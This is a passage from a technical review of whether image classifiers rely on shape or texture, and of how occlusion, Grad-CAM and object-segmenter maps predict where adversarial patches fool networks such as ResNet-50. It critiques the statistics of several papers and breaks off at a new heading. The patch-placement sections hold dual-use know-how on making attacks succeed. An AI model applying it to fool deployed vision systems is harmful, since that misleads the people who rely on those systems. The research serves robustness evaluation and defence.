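Burgert and colleagues used 800 images, 50 from each of 16 categories, and altered each one in four ways. They suppressed global shape by cutting the image into a 3 × 3 grid of tiles and shuffling them, and local shape by doing the same with a 6 × 6 grid, which gives tiles about 37 pixels wide. They suppressed texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the image to greyscale.

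Twenty people took part. Each saw only one version of any image, for a fifth of a second, and then chose its category from a list of names without icons. The score is accuracy on the altered images divided by accuracy on the originals.

| Observer | Global shape suppressed (%) | Local shape suppressed (%) | Texture suppressed (%) | Colour suppressed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
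| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture. A ResNet-50 with standard training keeps 80% of its accuracy when most of the fine texture is removed, but only 28% when the small tiles are shuffled. A ResNet-50 trained for longer on more varied images keeps 62% after the same shuffling, so the weakness isn't built into the design. CLIP comes closest to people in every column except colour, where EfficientNet is slightly closer.

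Reliance on texture also depends on the subject of the images. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on satellite and aerial photographs, suppressing texture substantially reduced its performance, probably because texture-like patterns define many of the categories, such as fields and residential areas. Most of the networks trained on medical images depended heavily on colour.

These results don't contradict the cue-conflict results, because a network can follow texture when it conflicts with shape and still classify an image correctly without it. Suppose a photograph of a cat gives "cat" a score of 2 from texture and 1.5 from shape, and the best rival label scores 1. If suppression removes the texture, "cat" still wins by 1.5 to 1. In a cue-conflict test that replaces the fur with elephant skin, "elephant" gets the 2 points from texture and beats "cat" by 2 to 1.5.

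### Weaknesses of the suppression test

The loss of accuracy depends on how much a network uses a cue and on how much of that cue the alteration removes. Burgert and colleagues measured how much of each cue remained after each alteration, on a scale where the original image scores 1. The bilateral filter left 0.52 of the texture measure, whereas shuffling a 6 × 6 grid left 0.18 of the shape measure. A network that relied equally on both cues would therefore probably lose more accuracy from the shuffling.

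Dividing one figure by the other can't correct for this, because the two measures mean different things. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, note that the shape measure compares edges at fixed positions. Moving a picture five pixels sideways lowers the measure substantially, although the object is unchanged. Shuffling the tiles moves the edges they contain without destroying them, so it may remove less shape than the 0.18 suggests. The texture measure is capped at 1, and the shuffled images score exactly 1, which would hide any fine detail that the tile borders add.

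Those borders do affect the networks. In a control experiment, Burgert and colleagues copied the border lines from a shuffled image onto the original, leaving the tiles in place. With an 8 × 8 grid, the standard ResNet-50 scored 0.54 with the lines alone and 0.07 with full shuffling. They correctly conclude that the lines don't explain the whole effect, but the lines alone produce about half of ResNet-50's loss. ConvNeXtV2 is much less sensitive to the lines, scoring 0.91 with the lines alone and 0.35 with full shuffling.

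Familiarity with pasted rectangles may also explain part of the benefit of modern training. The training method CutMix pastes a rectangle from one photograph into another, which creates borders much like those of a shuffled image. According to the training settings that Burgert and colleagues list, four networks were trained without CutMix and eight with it. When local shape was suppressed, the four kept between 22% and 42% of their accuracy, and the eight kept between 44% and 76%. The two groups differ in many other ways, so this is only suggestive, but Burgert and colleagues also warn that similarities between the alterations and the training methods may have influenced the results.

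The choice of images is another weakness. Burgert and colleagues mostly used the images that a ResNet-50 had classified with the most confidence. Such images can lose a lot of confidence before the label changes, so they probably make networks look less dependent on every cue. When they tested all 1,000 ImageNet categories, ResNet-50 kept an average of 62% of its accuracy with texture suppressed, compared with 80% on the selected images. Part of this difference may come from the categories, since telling two breeds of dog apart requires finer detail than telling a dog from a truck. With local shape suppressed, ResNet-50 kept an average of 24% of its accuracy across all the categories. Local shape mattered more than texture in 88% of them, though corn, zebras and stone walls depended unusually little on local shape.

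The scoring rule, which counted an answer as correct only if its probability was above 0.5, makes less difference. Accepting the most probable category instead raises the standard ResNet-50's accuracy from 28% to 36% with local shape suppressed and from 80% to 84% with texture suppressed.

The results therefore show that shuffling small tiles does more damage than this bilateral filter, but they don't establish the broader claim that these networks rely more on shape than on texture. A stronger filter or a gentler disruption of shape could reverse the order.

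### Replies from 2026

Jiang and colleagues tried to compare the two cues at equal doses. Their Semantic Degradation Index estimates how much an alteration blurs the differences between categories. They describe each image by a fixed set of hand-designed features, and find the directions in which the 16 categories of unaltered images differ most. They then compute the spread between categories, $S_B$, and the spread within them, $S_W$. With $J = S_B/S_W$, the index is

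$$\mathrm{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}.$$

For example, if $J$ falls from 2.0 to 1.2, the index is 0.4. An evaluator can then compare a blur and a distortion that both score 0.4, even though their settings are unrelated.

Jiang and colleagues applied Gaussian blur, which suppresses texture, and grid distortion, which bends the image smoothly, each at many strengths. At similar values of the index, all five convolutional networks they tested were less accurate under blur than under grid distortion. They take this as evidence that the networks rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues concluded.

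But Jiang and colleagues also replaced both alterations, using blur instead of the bilateral filter and smooth distortion instead of shuffled tiles, so it is hard to tell whether the matching caused the reversal. Their pilot test suggests that much of the reversal came from the new alterations. With each alteration at one fixed setting and no matching, ResNet-50 kept 64% of its accuracy under blur and 72% under distortion, and three of the other four convolutional networks also did worse under blur than under distortion. Replacing the shuffled tiles probably mattered more than replacing the filter, since Burgert and colleagues had found broadly similar patterns with Gaussian blur. Shuffling can cut a cat's ear in two, whereas smooth distortion bends the ear but leaves it attached to the head.

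The index may be unreliable because Jiang and colleagues chose the directions using the same 800 images on which they measured the separation. They also kept up to 512 components to describe those images, and with so many, some of the separation between categories is bound to be accidental. Even a harmless change could disturb this accidental separation and register as lost information. Choosing the directions on one set of images and measuring the separation on another would solve this. Jiang and colleagues did get broadly consistent trends from three other measures of separation, and they state that their conclusions depend on the alterations, networks, images and features they used.

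Kim and colleagues built a new test instead of repairing an old one. They chose ten categories that people recognize mainly by shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten that people recognize mainly by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. For each they made images that contain as little as possible of the other cue. The networks choose from all their labels, and the score takes into account how high the correct one ranks:

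$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i},$$

where $r_i$ is the rank of the correct label for image $i$. Ranks of 1, 2 and 10 on three images give a sensitivity of 0.53. Texture preference is the texture sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities. For ResNet-50 it was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images.

The separate scores are a clear improvement because they distinguish a network that uses both cues well from one that uses both poorly. The value of 0.49 is harder to interpret because it compares performance on two different sets of pictures, so making the shape pictures slightly easier would lower it. Kim and colleagues chose categories and images in which both cues are easy to recognize, which makes a balanced result more likely. Their test is therefore a good reason to doubt the 0.77, but it doesn't establish that ResNet-50 gives texture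 and shape equal weight in ordinary photographs.

### The Texture Association Value

All these tests use altered or artificial images. In *Err on the Side of Texture*, Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024) studied how texture affects the classification of ordinary photographs. They first gave ResNet-50 and other networks 362,880 synthetic pictures of 56 textures, such as "striped" and "waffled", and recorded which of ImageNet's 1,000 labels each picture received.

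The Texture Association Value measures how closely texture $i$ and label $j$ belong together:

$$\mathrm{TAV}_{ij} = P_{ij}\,(1-H_i)\,Q_{ij}\,(1-K_j).$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is the share of pictures of texture $i$ that the classifier labels $j$, and $Q_{ij}$ is the share of pictures labeled $j$ that show texture $i$. The entropy $H_i$ is 0 if all pictures of texture $i$ receive the same label, and grows as they spread over more labels. Similarly, the entropy $K_j$ is 0 if all pictures labeled $j$ show the same texture, and grows as they spread over more textures. Suppose the classifier labels 60% of waffled pictures "waffle iron", 80% of the pictures with that label are waffled, $H_i$ is 0.3 and $K_j$ is 0.2. The value is then 0.6 × (1 − 0.3) × 0.8 × (1 − 0.2) ≈ 0.27.

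The formula works as intended only if both entropies lie between 0 and 1. Hoak and colleagues' printed definitions don't scale the entropies to the number of classes, so they can be much larger. If both are above 1, both brackets are negative and their product is positive, so a texture and a label that are only loosely connected could get a high value. Scaling the entropies to between 0 and 1 first would prevent this.

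Many of the strongest associations make sense, such as the one between grids and window screens. Others are more worrying, such as ResNet-50's association of paisley with aprons, which don't need a paisley pattern. As Hoak and colleagues point out, distinguishing a waffle from a pancake may well require the waffled texture, so a strong association isn't necessarily a fault.

Hoak and colleagues then used these values to study natural adversarial examples, which are unaltered photographs that networks misclassify with high confidence. They assigned each of the 7,500 photographs in the ImageNet-A collection the texture whose row of association values best matched the network's output probabilities. In over 90% of the photographs, this texture differed from the one most common for the correct label. In up to 60%, it was the one most common for the wrong label that the network gave. They conclude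 that misleading textures explain these errors.

The problem with this argument is that the method identifies the texture from the same output that contains the error. Suppose a network labels a photograph of a dragonfly "honeycomb" with 0.99 confidence. The method will then pick a texture strongly associated with "honeycomb", whether or not the photograph contains it. With 56 textures to choose from, that texture will usually differ from the typical one for dragonflies. Almost any collection of confident errors would therefore produce a high rate of mismatches, whatever caused the errors. The same problem also affects the finding that accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs is up to 66 percentage points higher when the texture is the usual one for the class.

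Hoak and colleagues checked the method against human judgement. Ten graduate students each chose the best of four textures for 200 photographs. Their choices matched the method's 61% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Agreement was over 90% for "hairy" and "fluffy" but only 13% for "cobwebbed". The photographs came from the ordinary ImageNet test images, most of which ResNet-50 classifies correctly. The check would be more informative on the natural adversarial examples, where the visible texture is more likely to be typical of a class other than the label.

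The responses to the texture pictures don't have this problem, because the texture of each picture was known in advance. ResNet-50 labeled more than 25,000 of the pictures, about 7%, with confidence above 0.96. A repeated pattern can therefore be enough to produce a confident label without a complete object, although this doesn't show how often such patterns determine the label of an ordinary photograph.

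### Small local structure

Part of the dispute is about definitions. Geirhos and colleagues define texture as a region whose statistics are the same throughout, and they allow it to contain small shapes, as in their picture of many bottles. Burgert and colleagues count the contours of an object's parts as local shape. The neck of a bottle can therefore count as texture in the cue-conflict test and as local shape in the suppression test. Burgert and colleagues suggest that the original cue-conflict result may have reflected reliance on local shape.

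Both sides accept that small local structure can be enough to determine a classifier's decision. Geirhos and colleagues report results for BagNets, versions of ResNet-50 that can use only small squares of the image and can't learn how distant parts fit together. With 33 × 33 pixel squares, the correct ImageNet label was among the five most probable for 86.4% of the photographs, compared with 92.9% for the standard ResNet-50. With 9 × 9 pixel squares, the figure was still 70.0%. In the suppression test, the standard ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy after the nine large tiles were shuffled, so it could often recognize an object from its parts in the wrong arrangement.

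BagNets combine evidence from squares all over the image, so their accuracy doesn't show that a single small square can determine the label, which is what an adversarial patch would have to do.

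## Turning measurements into a map of sensitive regions

Blurring the texture or shuffling the tiles of an image changes the whole image, so neither test can show which part a classifier's decision depends on. A sensitivity map scores each region of the image by how much the output depends on it. An evaluator can make one by hiding regions in turn, by overlaying many occlusions that caused errors, or by using the network's gradients. A map of where the object is can serve as a substitute that takes less work. Only tests that hide regions support a firm conclusion about adversarial patches, and only when hiding a region causes an error, which shows that a patch there can cause one. If hiding the region causes no error, it may still be vulnerable to a different patch.

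### Sliding a mask across the image

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across photographs to find out whether a network was locating the object or relying on its surroundings. If $x_p$ is the image $x$ with region $p$ hidden, the occlusion score of the region is the drop in confidence,

$$s_p = p(\ell(x) \mid x) - p(\ell(x) \mid x_p).$$

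They also recorded the most probable label at each position of the square. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face but not the ball in the picture, the most probable label was "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature in an upper layer responded to text on the car, but covering the wheel reduced the probability of the correct label more. The part of an image that produces the strongest activation is therefore not always the part that the classification depends on.

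Small masks give a sharp but noisy map, and large ones blur it. *Grad-CAM* (2016) compares masks from 10 to 90 pixels wide and judges 35 × 35 a good compromise, based on how the map looks. A map meant to predict the effect of a patch should instead use a mask the same size as the patch.

The stride, the distance between neighbouring mask positions, determines how many times the classifier must run. On a 224 × 224 image, a 35 × 35 mask has 36,100 positions at a stride of 1, each requiring one run. A stride of 7 reduces this to 784 runs, and every skipped position is still within 3 pixels of a tested one both horizontally and vertically. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) used masks 3, 17 and 65 pixels wide, centred on every pixel in turn. Testing 60 versions of its networks this way took about two hours per image, so most of the analysis used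 only one version of each design.

Overlapping masks give each pixel several scores. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) averages the scores of all the masks that cover the pixel. Averaging makes the map smooth, but it can hide a weakness. If one of four masks lowers the confidence by 0.8 and the other three have no effect, the pixel scores only 0.2. An attacker needs only one position that works, so an evaluator studying patches should keep the result for each mask position.

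Hiding one region at a time also misses evidence that appears more than once. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the occlusion score compares the full image with the image minus one region and leaves out all other combinations of regions. If a network can recognize a face from either eye, hiding either one alone may change nothing, and both eyes will then look unimportant on the map.

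This may be why occlusion did badly on microscope slides in *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026), since a slide can contain many areas of tumour and hiding one leaves the others. The evaluation measured how well each map ranked tumour tissue above other tissue, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Occlusion scored 0.625 and a newer search method scored 0.949. However, a map can find the tumour without showing exactly what the classifier uses.

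### Overlaying problematic samples

Fawzi and Frossard's sampler produces sets of black boxes that cause errors. They published individual examples, but an evaluator could overlay hundreds of them and count how often each pixel is covered. Dividing each count by the coverage expected from the prior corrects for the tendency of random boxes to land near the middle of the image, because by Bayes' rule

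$$\frac{P(u \text{ covered} \mid \text{error})}{P(u \text{ covered})} = \frac{P(\text{error} \mid u \text{ covered})}{P(\text{error})}$$

for any pixel $u$. Suppose the harmful samples cover the central pixel 70% of the time and a pixel near a corner 18% of the time, compared with 58% and 9% for random boxes. The raw overlay is much darker in the centre, but the ratio is 1.2 for the centre and 2.0 for the corner, so covering the corner is the better sign of an error.

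Since each sample has three boxes, an overlay can show errors that require hiding two regions at once. It also marks harmless pixels as somewhat sensitive, such as cheek pixels that the boxes cover along with the nose.

### Maps from gradients and from object segmenters

Grad-CAM needs only one run of the network and one gradient computation. It uses the last convolutional layer, where each filter $k$ produces a coarse grid of responses $A^k$, often 7 × 7 for a whole photograph. As Bai, Luo and Zhao (2021) set it out in *Inconspicuous Adversarial Patches for Fooling Image Recognition Systems on Mobile Devices*, the method has two steps. It first averages the gradient of the class score $z_c$ over the $Z$ cells of the grid to get a weight for each filter, and then adds up the weighted responses:

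$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad M_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

Stretching a 7 × 7 map to 224 × 224 pixels makes each cell 32 pixels wide, so the map can't separate an eye from a nearby nose.

Bai and colleagues call the result a vulnerability map and place the patch in its highest area. *Seeing Isn't Believing* also uses Grad-CAM to place patches, with a ResNet-50 standing in for the network under attack. Its reason is that this placement maximizes the patches' effect, but that is an assumption, because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change in the network's responses, whereas a patch replaces everything in its region.

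The formula also uses the score of only one class and sets negative values to zero. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) warns that maps based on a single class score can miss regions where a small change raises the score of a rival class. It also describes how to train networks so that their maps highlight the edges of the image, which is a good reason not to rely on such a map for a network from an untrusted source.

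Kimhi and colleagues make their map without the classifier, using a segmenter, a network that labels every pixel as a kind of object or as background. The value of a pixel is 1 minus its background probability, and the value of a location is the sum over the pixels that a patch would cover there. They call this a "useful but not perfect proxy" for the worst location, since much of the object often lies outside the most sensitive area. The map is also the same for every classifier, so it can't explain why one is more vulnerable than another. Their segmenter was trained on PASCAL VOC, which has only 20 kinds of object. Bananas aren't among them, so the segmenter should treat a banana as background, although ImageNet has a category for it.

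### A filled square is an unusual input

The main problem with masking is that a plain square in the middle of a photograph is itself unusual, so confidence may drop because of the square and not because of what it hides. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, call this missingness bias. As they blacked out more 16 × 16 squares of ImageNet photographs, ResNet-50 increasingly predicted a few unrelated labels, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Its predictions changed quickly even when they blacked out the least relevant squares first.

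The bias is probably milder in a sliding-mask map than in the experiment by Jain and colleagues, because a single black square doesn't look like a crossword the way scattered squares do. A 35 × 35 mask also covers only 2.4% of a 224 × 224 image, and *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) reports that the bias tends to grow with the share of the image that is hidden. The bias could still account for small differences between regions.

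Sridhar and colleagues give a medical example, in which a classifier changed its answer from "tumor" to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant parts of a brain scan and left the tumour visible. To measure the bias, they compare how often the classifier gives each label with and without masks. If $q_c$ is the share of masked images with label $c$ and $p_c$ the share of unmasked ones, the bias is

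$$\sum_c q_c \ln\frac{q_c}{p_c}.$$

If half of the unmasked scans and 80% of the masked ones are labelled "healthy", and the rest "tumor", the bias is 0.19. A value of 0 doesn't prove that the masks are harmless, because they could flip equal numbers of scans in each direction.

There are several ways to reduce the bias:

- Vision transformers divide an image into squares called tokens and can process it with some of them missing. Jain and colleagues found that dropping tokens largely avoided the problem. The design alone isn't enough, since the brain scan classifier was also a vision transformer, but with black squares as the fill.
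- A network can learn to cope with masks. McCoyd, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Minority Reports Defense*, trained on partly hidden images and gave the network a second input that marks the hidden pixels. The result is a different classifier, however, and its map may not apply to the original.
- Sridhar and colleagues leave the network alone and apply a learned linear correction to its output scores. They fit the correction so that masked images get the same labels as unmasked ones, even when the mask hides the tumour itself. It might therefore also cancel some of the drop that a map is supposed to record.

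### How much the fill matters

A linear model shows why no choice of fill is neutral. Suppose the output is the sum of each pixel's value times its weight. Pixel A has a value of 0.1 and a weight of 2, and pixel B has a value of 0.9 and a weight of 1. Setting A to zero lowers the output by 0.2, and setting B to zero lowers it by 0.9, so B seems more important. Adding random noise with a mean of 0.5 instead changes the output by 1.0 on average for A and by 0.5 for B, so A seems more important. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proves that the best way to rank pixels in a linear model depends on the fill in this way. In practice, covering a black cat with a black mask has little effect, however much the classifier depends on the cat.

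Picard and colleagues compared more than 15 kinds of map for ResNet-50 on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, and the ranking of the maps also depended heavily on the fill. The fills that removed the most information tended to produce the most unnatural images.

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) found in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* that a bad fill for hidden regions can make a good map look worthless. They tested maps of a breast MRI classifier by hiding regions in each map's order of importance and averaging the classifier's remaining confidence. A lower average means a better map.

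| Way of hiding a region | Random map | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 |
| Removal inside the transformer | 0.512 | 0.336 |

When regions are filled with black, Grad-CAM is barely better than a random map, but removing the regions' tokens inside the transformer separates the two maps clearly. Poolpol and colleagues blame fixed fill values for producing unnatural inputs. But their black was far darker than anything in the scans, and filling with each scan's darkest value separates the maps almost as well as removing tokens. An evaluator who can't remove tokens may therefore do reasonably well with a less extreme fill. The classifier was right only 57% of the time, and the test covers a single task, so the ranking of the maps may not hold for other networks.

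### From a mask to a patch

Missingness bias is a defect in a map meant to explain a decision. It matters much less for an attack, since an attacker who wants any wrong label doesn't care whether the label changes because the square hides evidence or because it looks odd.

A grey square that changes an image's label is already a successful untargeted patch, because an attacker who may set those pixels freely can copy it. If $x_{p,c}$ is the image with content $c$ at location $p$, and $f$ is the classifier's label, then

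$$\max_{c}\,[f(x_{p,c}) \neq \ell(x)] \;\ge\; [f(x_{p,\text{grey}}) \neq \ell(x)],$$

where each bracket is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Averaging both sides over the images that the classifier gets right without a patch turns the left side into the highest possible untargeted attack success rate at $p$ and the right side into the error rate under the grey mask. The occlusion error rate is therefore a lower bound on untargeted vulnerability at that location. *OccRob* (2023) separates occlusions of a single colour from occlusions whose pixels can each have a different colour, and the argument relies only on the former being a special case of the latter.

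Testing several fills gives a tighter lower bound on how often an attacker can succeed. If a grey square causes errors on 120 of 1,000 images and a white square causes errors on 50 other images, an attacker who can adapt the patch to each image can succeed on at least 17% of them.

The bound has several limits:

- It applies to the region that the mask covered. It extends to a larger patch that contains this region, because the attacker can leave the extra pixels as they were, but not to a smaller patch or a different place.
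- It assumes unrestricted pixels. A patch that has to look like a leaf can't copy a grey square, and a printed sticker may not reproduce its colour exactly.
- It makes no claim about targeted attacks. A mask that turns "pomeranian" into "tennis ball" is no help to someone who wants "toaster".
- It doesn't predict the success of a particular patch used on all images, such as the toaster sticker, whose pixels are already fixed. A grey square at one location is itself such a patch, so the best universal patch for that location must do at least as well. But this no longer holds if the evaluator picks the worst fill or location separately for each image.

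The evaluator also has to test the classifier people will actually use. Correcting for missingness bias can improve an explanation, but it removes errors that an attacker could cause in the uncorrected classifier.

### Evidence removed and evidence added

A location where a mask does no harm isn't necessarily safe from a patch. A mask mainly removes evidence for the correct label, while a patch removes whatever it covers and can also add evidence for another label.

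Suppose the correct class has a score of 6 and the next-highest class has a score of 4. Region A contributes 3 to the correct class's score, and region B contributes 0.2. The last column assumes these are the only two labels.

| Change to the image | Correct class | Rival | Confidence in the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 4 | 0.88 |
| Mask on A | 3 | 4 | 0.27 |
| Mask on B | 5.8 | 4 | 0.86 |
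| Patch on B that adds 2.5 to the rival | 5.8 | 6.5 | 0.33 |

Masking region A changes the label, while masking region B lowers the confidence by only 0.02. B would therefore look safe on a sensitivity map, even though an adversarial patch placed there succeeds.

Let $m$ be the margin between the two scores, $r$ the part of it that disappears when the region is covered, and $a$ the amount that the patch's own content takes off the margin. The patch succeeds if

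$$r + a > m.$$

A mask test measures $r$ well if the fill adds little, but it doesn't measure $a$. At B, the patch needs an $a$ of more than 1.8. The value of $r$ can also be negative. *Grad-CAM* found places where a mask raised the score of "tiger cat", possibly because it hid evidence for another class. A patch there would have to make up for the evidence it covered.

Margins are better than confidences for making this kind of map. Covering a region that accounts for 5 points of a 10-point margin halves the margin but lowers the confidence by less than 0.01.

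An example in *Jujutsu* (Chen, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2023) shows both effects. A patch made a classifier label a picture of a drumstick "toaster". Masking the patch removed the evidence for "toaster", but the classifier then labelled the picture "monitor", because the part under the patch was still missing. When a generative network filled in that part, the classifier labelled the picture "drumstick". The defence also relies on a universal patch tending to keep its effect when moved to the least sensitive region of another image, where $r$ should be close to zero.

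A patch's location can matter at least as much as its content. McCoyd and colleagues searched for 6 × 6 patches that would make a network assign a specific, very unlikely label to a handwritten digit. For the digits where they found at least one such patch, patches worked in an average of 41 of the 529 possible positions. Their search may have missed some working positions, but position clearly mattered for this difficult attack.

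### What each measurement predicts

Occlusion tests estimate $r$ for each location, from which we can predict that patches will work best on the parts of the object that the classifier relies on, such as the nose in the VGG-Face samples. Pose tests also suggest that the object is a sensitive region. If turning a bus changes the label while everything else stays the same, the margin must depend on how the parts of the bus look from familiar angles. But turning the bus changes all its parts at once, so a pose test can't show which part matters most.

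If a classifier relies on the background, patches should also be able to work away from the object. Such a patch might hide helpful scenery, but it would probably have more effect by imitating another class's scenery, which increases $a$. If so, the ResNet-50 trained on nine classes should be more vulnerable to patches beside the object than the ImageNet-trained one, which has a much smaller background gap. This prediction is uncertain because a background test replaces the entire scene, while a patch may cover only 5% of the image.

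If a classifier relies on local structure, a patch should work almost anywhere in the image. BagNets, for example, add up evidence from small squares regardless of their arrangement, so a patch full of strong cues for a rival class adds about the same $a$ wherever it is placed.

These predictions can all be right, but for patches of different strength. With a margin of 2, a patch that adds 2.5 succeeds wherever $r$ is above $-0.5$. A patch that adds 1.5 succeeds only where $r$ is above 0.5, and one that adds 0.5 only where $r$ is above 1.5. A sensitivity map should therefore be most useful for weak patches, such as small ones, and for classifiers that are hard to fool. A fair test of the map needs patches that fail in many places, because you can't tell from a patch that works everywhere whether location matters.

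## Testing whether patches work best where the map predicts

If a sensitivity map predicts where an adversarial patch succeeds, patches placed using the map should succeed more often than the same patches placed at random. They usually do, but only by a few percentage points, and they succeed far less often than patches placed by an attacker who has tried every position. It is unclear whether the advantage over random placement comes from the image content the patch covers or from the pattern it adds.

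### How much an object map helps

The largest placement test is PatchMap, which Kimhi and colleagues released in August 2025. They took ten patches from an existing collection, each optimised for a different target label and known to work on several networks. They pasted them onto ImageNet photographs at every second pixel, in three sizes, and recorded ResNet-50's label and confidence each time. Any wrong label counts as a success, even if it isn't the patch's target. Because a patch's content stays the same, any difference in success between positions is due to the position.

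They then compared three placement rules. One picks a random position, one uses the best of four preset offsets from the centre of the image, and one puts the patch where it covers the largest area of the object, according to their segmenter. The table shows the success rates on ResNet-50 for two of the patches, along with the share of images for which the patch fools the model in at least one position. The last column is the gain from the object map divided by the gain from the best position, both measured relative to random placement.

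| Patch and size in pixels | Preset offset | Random | Object map | Best position for each image | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Plate", 50 × 50 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.84 | 16% |
| "Plate", 25 × 25 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 3% |
| "Electric guitar", 50 × 50 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.94 | 6% |
| "Electric guitar", 25 × 25 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 5% |

For the large Plate patch, the object map recovers 0.07 of a possible 0.45, or about 16%. In the other three cases, it recovers 3 to 6%.

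The best position is a demanding standard because finding it takes thousands of trials on the network under attack. The map does better when compared with random placement, whose success rate equals the average share of positions that work. The large Plate patch fools the network in at least one position on 84% of images, and random placement succeeds 39% of the time. On the images where the patch can succeed, it therefore works in about 46% of positions on average. The object map picks a working position on about 55% of those images.

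These calculations assume that both sets of figures come from the same images, which is uncertain. Both include only images that the network classifies correctly without a patch. But the sweep as described would need 19 billion runs of the network, and Kimhi and colleagues say they ran 110 million. They mention leaving out positions where the patch would stick out of the frame, but that removes only about a fifth of the total. 110 million runs would cover roughly 11,000 of the 1.5 million combinations of image, patch and size. The best-position rates therefore probably come from a small subset of the images, whereas the paper describes the comparison of placement rules as using the whole validation set. If the subset is representative, the 16% is about right.

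### Problems with the PatchMap results

The paper's text overstates the advantage of the object map. It claims an average gain of 8 percentage points over random placement, but the gains in its table range from 2 to 7 points and average 4. For the large Plate patch on the four networks with standard training, the average is 6.5. The claimed gain of 13 points over preset offsets matches the table for that patch, but the offsets are a weak baseline, since they did worse than random placement in 24 of the 25 combinations of network, patch and size.

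Kimhi and colleagues also say that a 10 × 10 patch covers barely 2% of the image. The correct figure is 0.2%, since the patch covers 100 of 50,176 pixels. They report that a patch of this size fools ResNet-18 on 27% of images when placed using the object map and 18% when placed at random. This 9-point gain is larger than any in the table, and 10 pixels isn't among the sizes they list for the matching graph.

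The evidence that the object map helps is stronger than the evidence for how much it helps. The map beat random placement in all 25 combinations, though these share one segmenter and only three patches, so they are not independent tests. If the comparison used the whole validation set, the sampling error is below one point, and even the 2-point gains are unlikely to be due to chance. A better map might produce larger gains, since this segmenter recognizes only 20 kinds of object.

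The most important missing control is a plain square. The object map picks the position where the patch hides the most of the object, so hiding might account for the entire gain. This is especially hard to rule out for the smallest patches. When Kimhi and colleagues shrank the Plate patch to 10 × 10 pixels, it still fooled ResNet-50 in at least one position on 69% of the images, compared with 79% at 25 × 25. Shrinking a pattern to a fifth of its width removes most of its detail. Either enough of the pattern survives to mislead the network, or almost any small square in the wrong place would mislead it. Testing grey squares in the same positions would have distinguished these explanations.

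### Placing patches by saliency

In *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None*, Fendley, Lennon and colleagues (2020) used gradients from the network under attack, a ResNet-50, rather than an object map to find the most salient regions, meaning those that most affect the score of the correct label. The patches in this test were opaque, although most of the paper concerns semi-transparent ones. During training they placed the patches at the most salient position, at the least salient position or at random, then tested each kind of patch in all three placements. They counted an attack as successful only if the network gave the target label.

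Success depended strongly on the target label, so they grouped the labels by how well the patches worked. The table shows success rates in percent for the middle 15 and bottom 15 labels.

| Target labels | Position in training | Tested at most salient position | Tested at random | Tested at least salient position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 15 | Random | 89.7 | 84.2 | 76.7 |
| Middle 15 | Most salient | 88.8 | 82.1 | 73.3 |
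| Middle 15 | Least salient | 72.9 | 65.3 | 88.5 |
| Bottom 15 | Random | 42.7 | 34.9 | 23.8 |
| Bottom 15 | Most salient | 47.5 | 34.3 | 23.8 |
| Bottom 15 | Least salient | 25.6 | 18.8 | 49.7 |

When patches were trained at random positions, placing them at the most salient position instead of a random one raised their success rate by 5.6 percentage points in the middle group and 7.8 in the bottom group. The gain was 1.2 points in the top group, where random placement already succeeded 94.8% of the time.

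Fendley and colleagues called the gain slight and not statistically significant, and concluded that attackers may as well choose positions at random. They don't say which test they used. Assuming the 15 labels in a group are independent, the 5.6-point gain has a 95% margin of error of about 3 points and would be significant, while the 7.8-point gain has a margin of about 11 points and would not be.

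However, the labels may not be independent. Each label's printed rate is a multiple of 1/128, which suggests that it comes from 128 images rather than the 512 the text mentions. If each position had its own small sample of images, an easy sample would have raised the rates of all 15 labels together. The gaps between the most and least salient positions, 13 and 19 points, are harder to attribute to chance. The table therefore supports the map more strongly than the paper concludes.

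It also shows a serious limit of the map, since a region that looks unimportant on it isn't safe from an attacker who designs a patch for that region. In the middle group, patches trained at the least salient position succeeded there 88.5% of the time, about as often as randomly trained patches at the most salient position. In the bottom group they succeeded 49.7% of the time, the highest rate in that group. This may be because the least salient positions tend to be near the edges of the image, where a patch can specialise in a narrower range of surroundings.

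### Success away from the object

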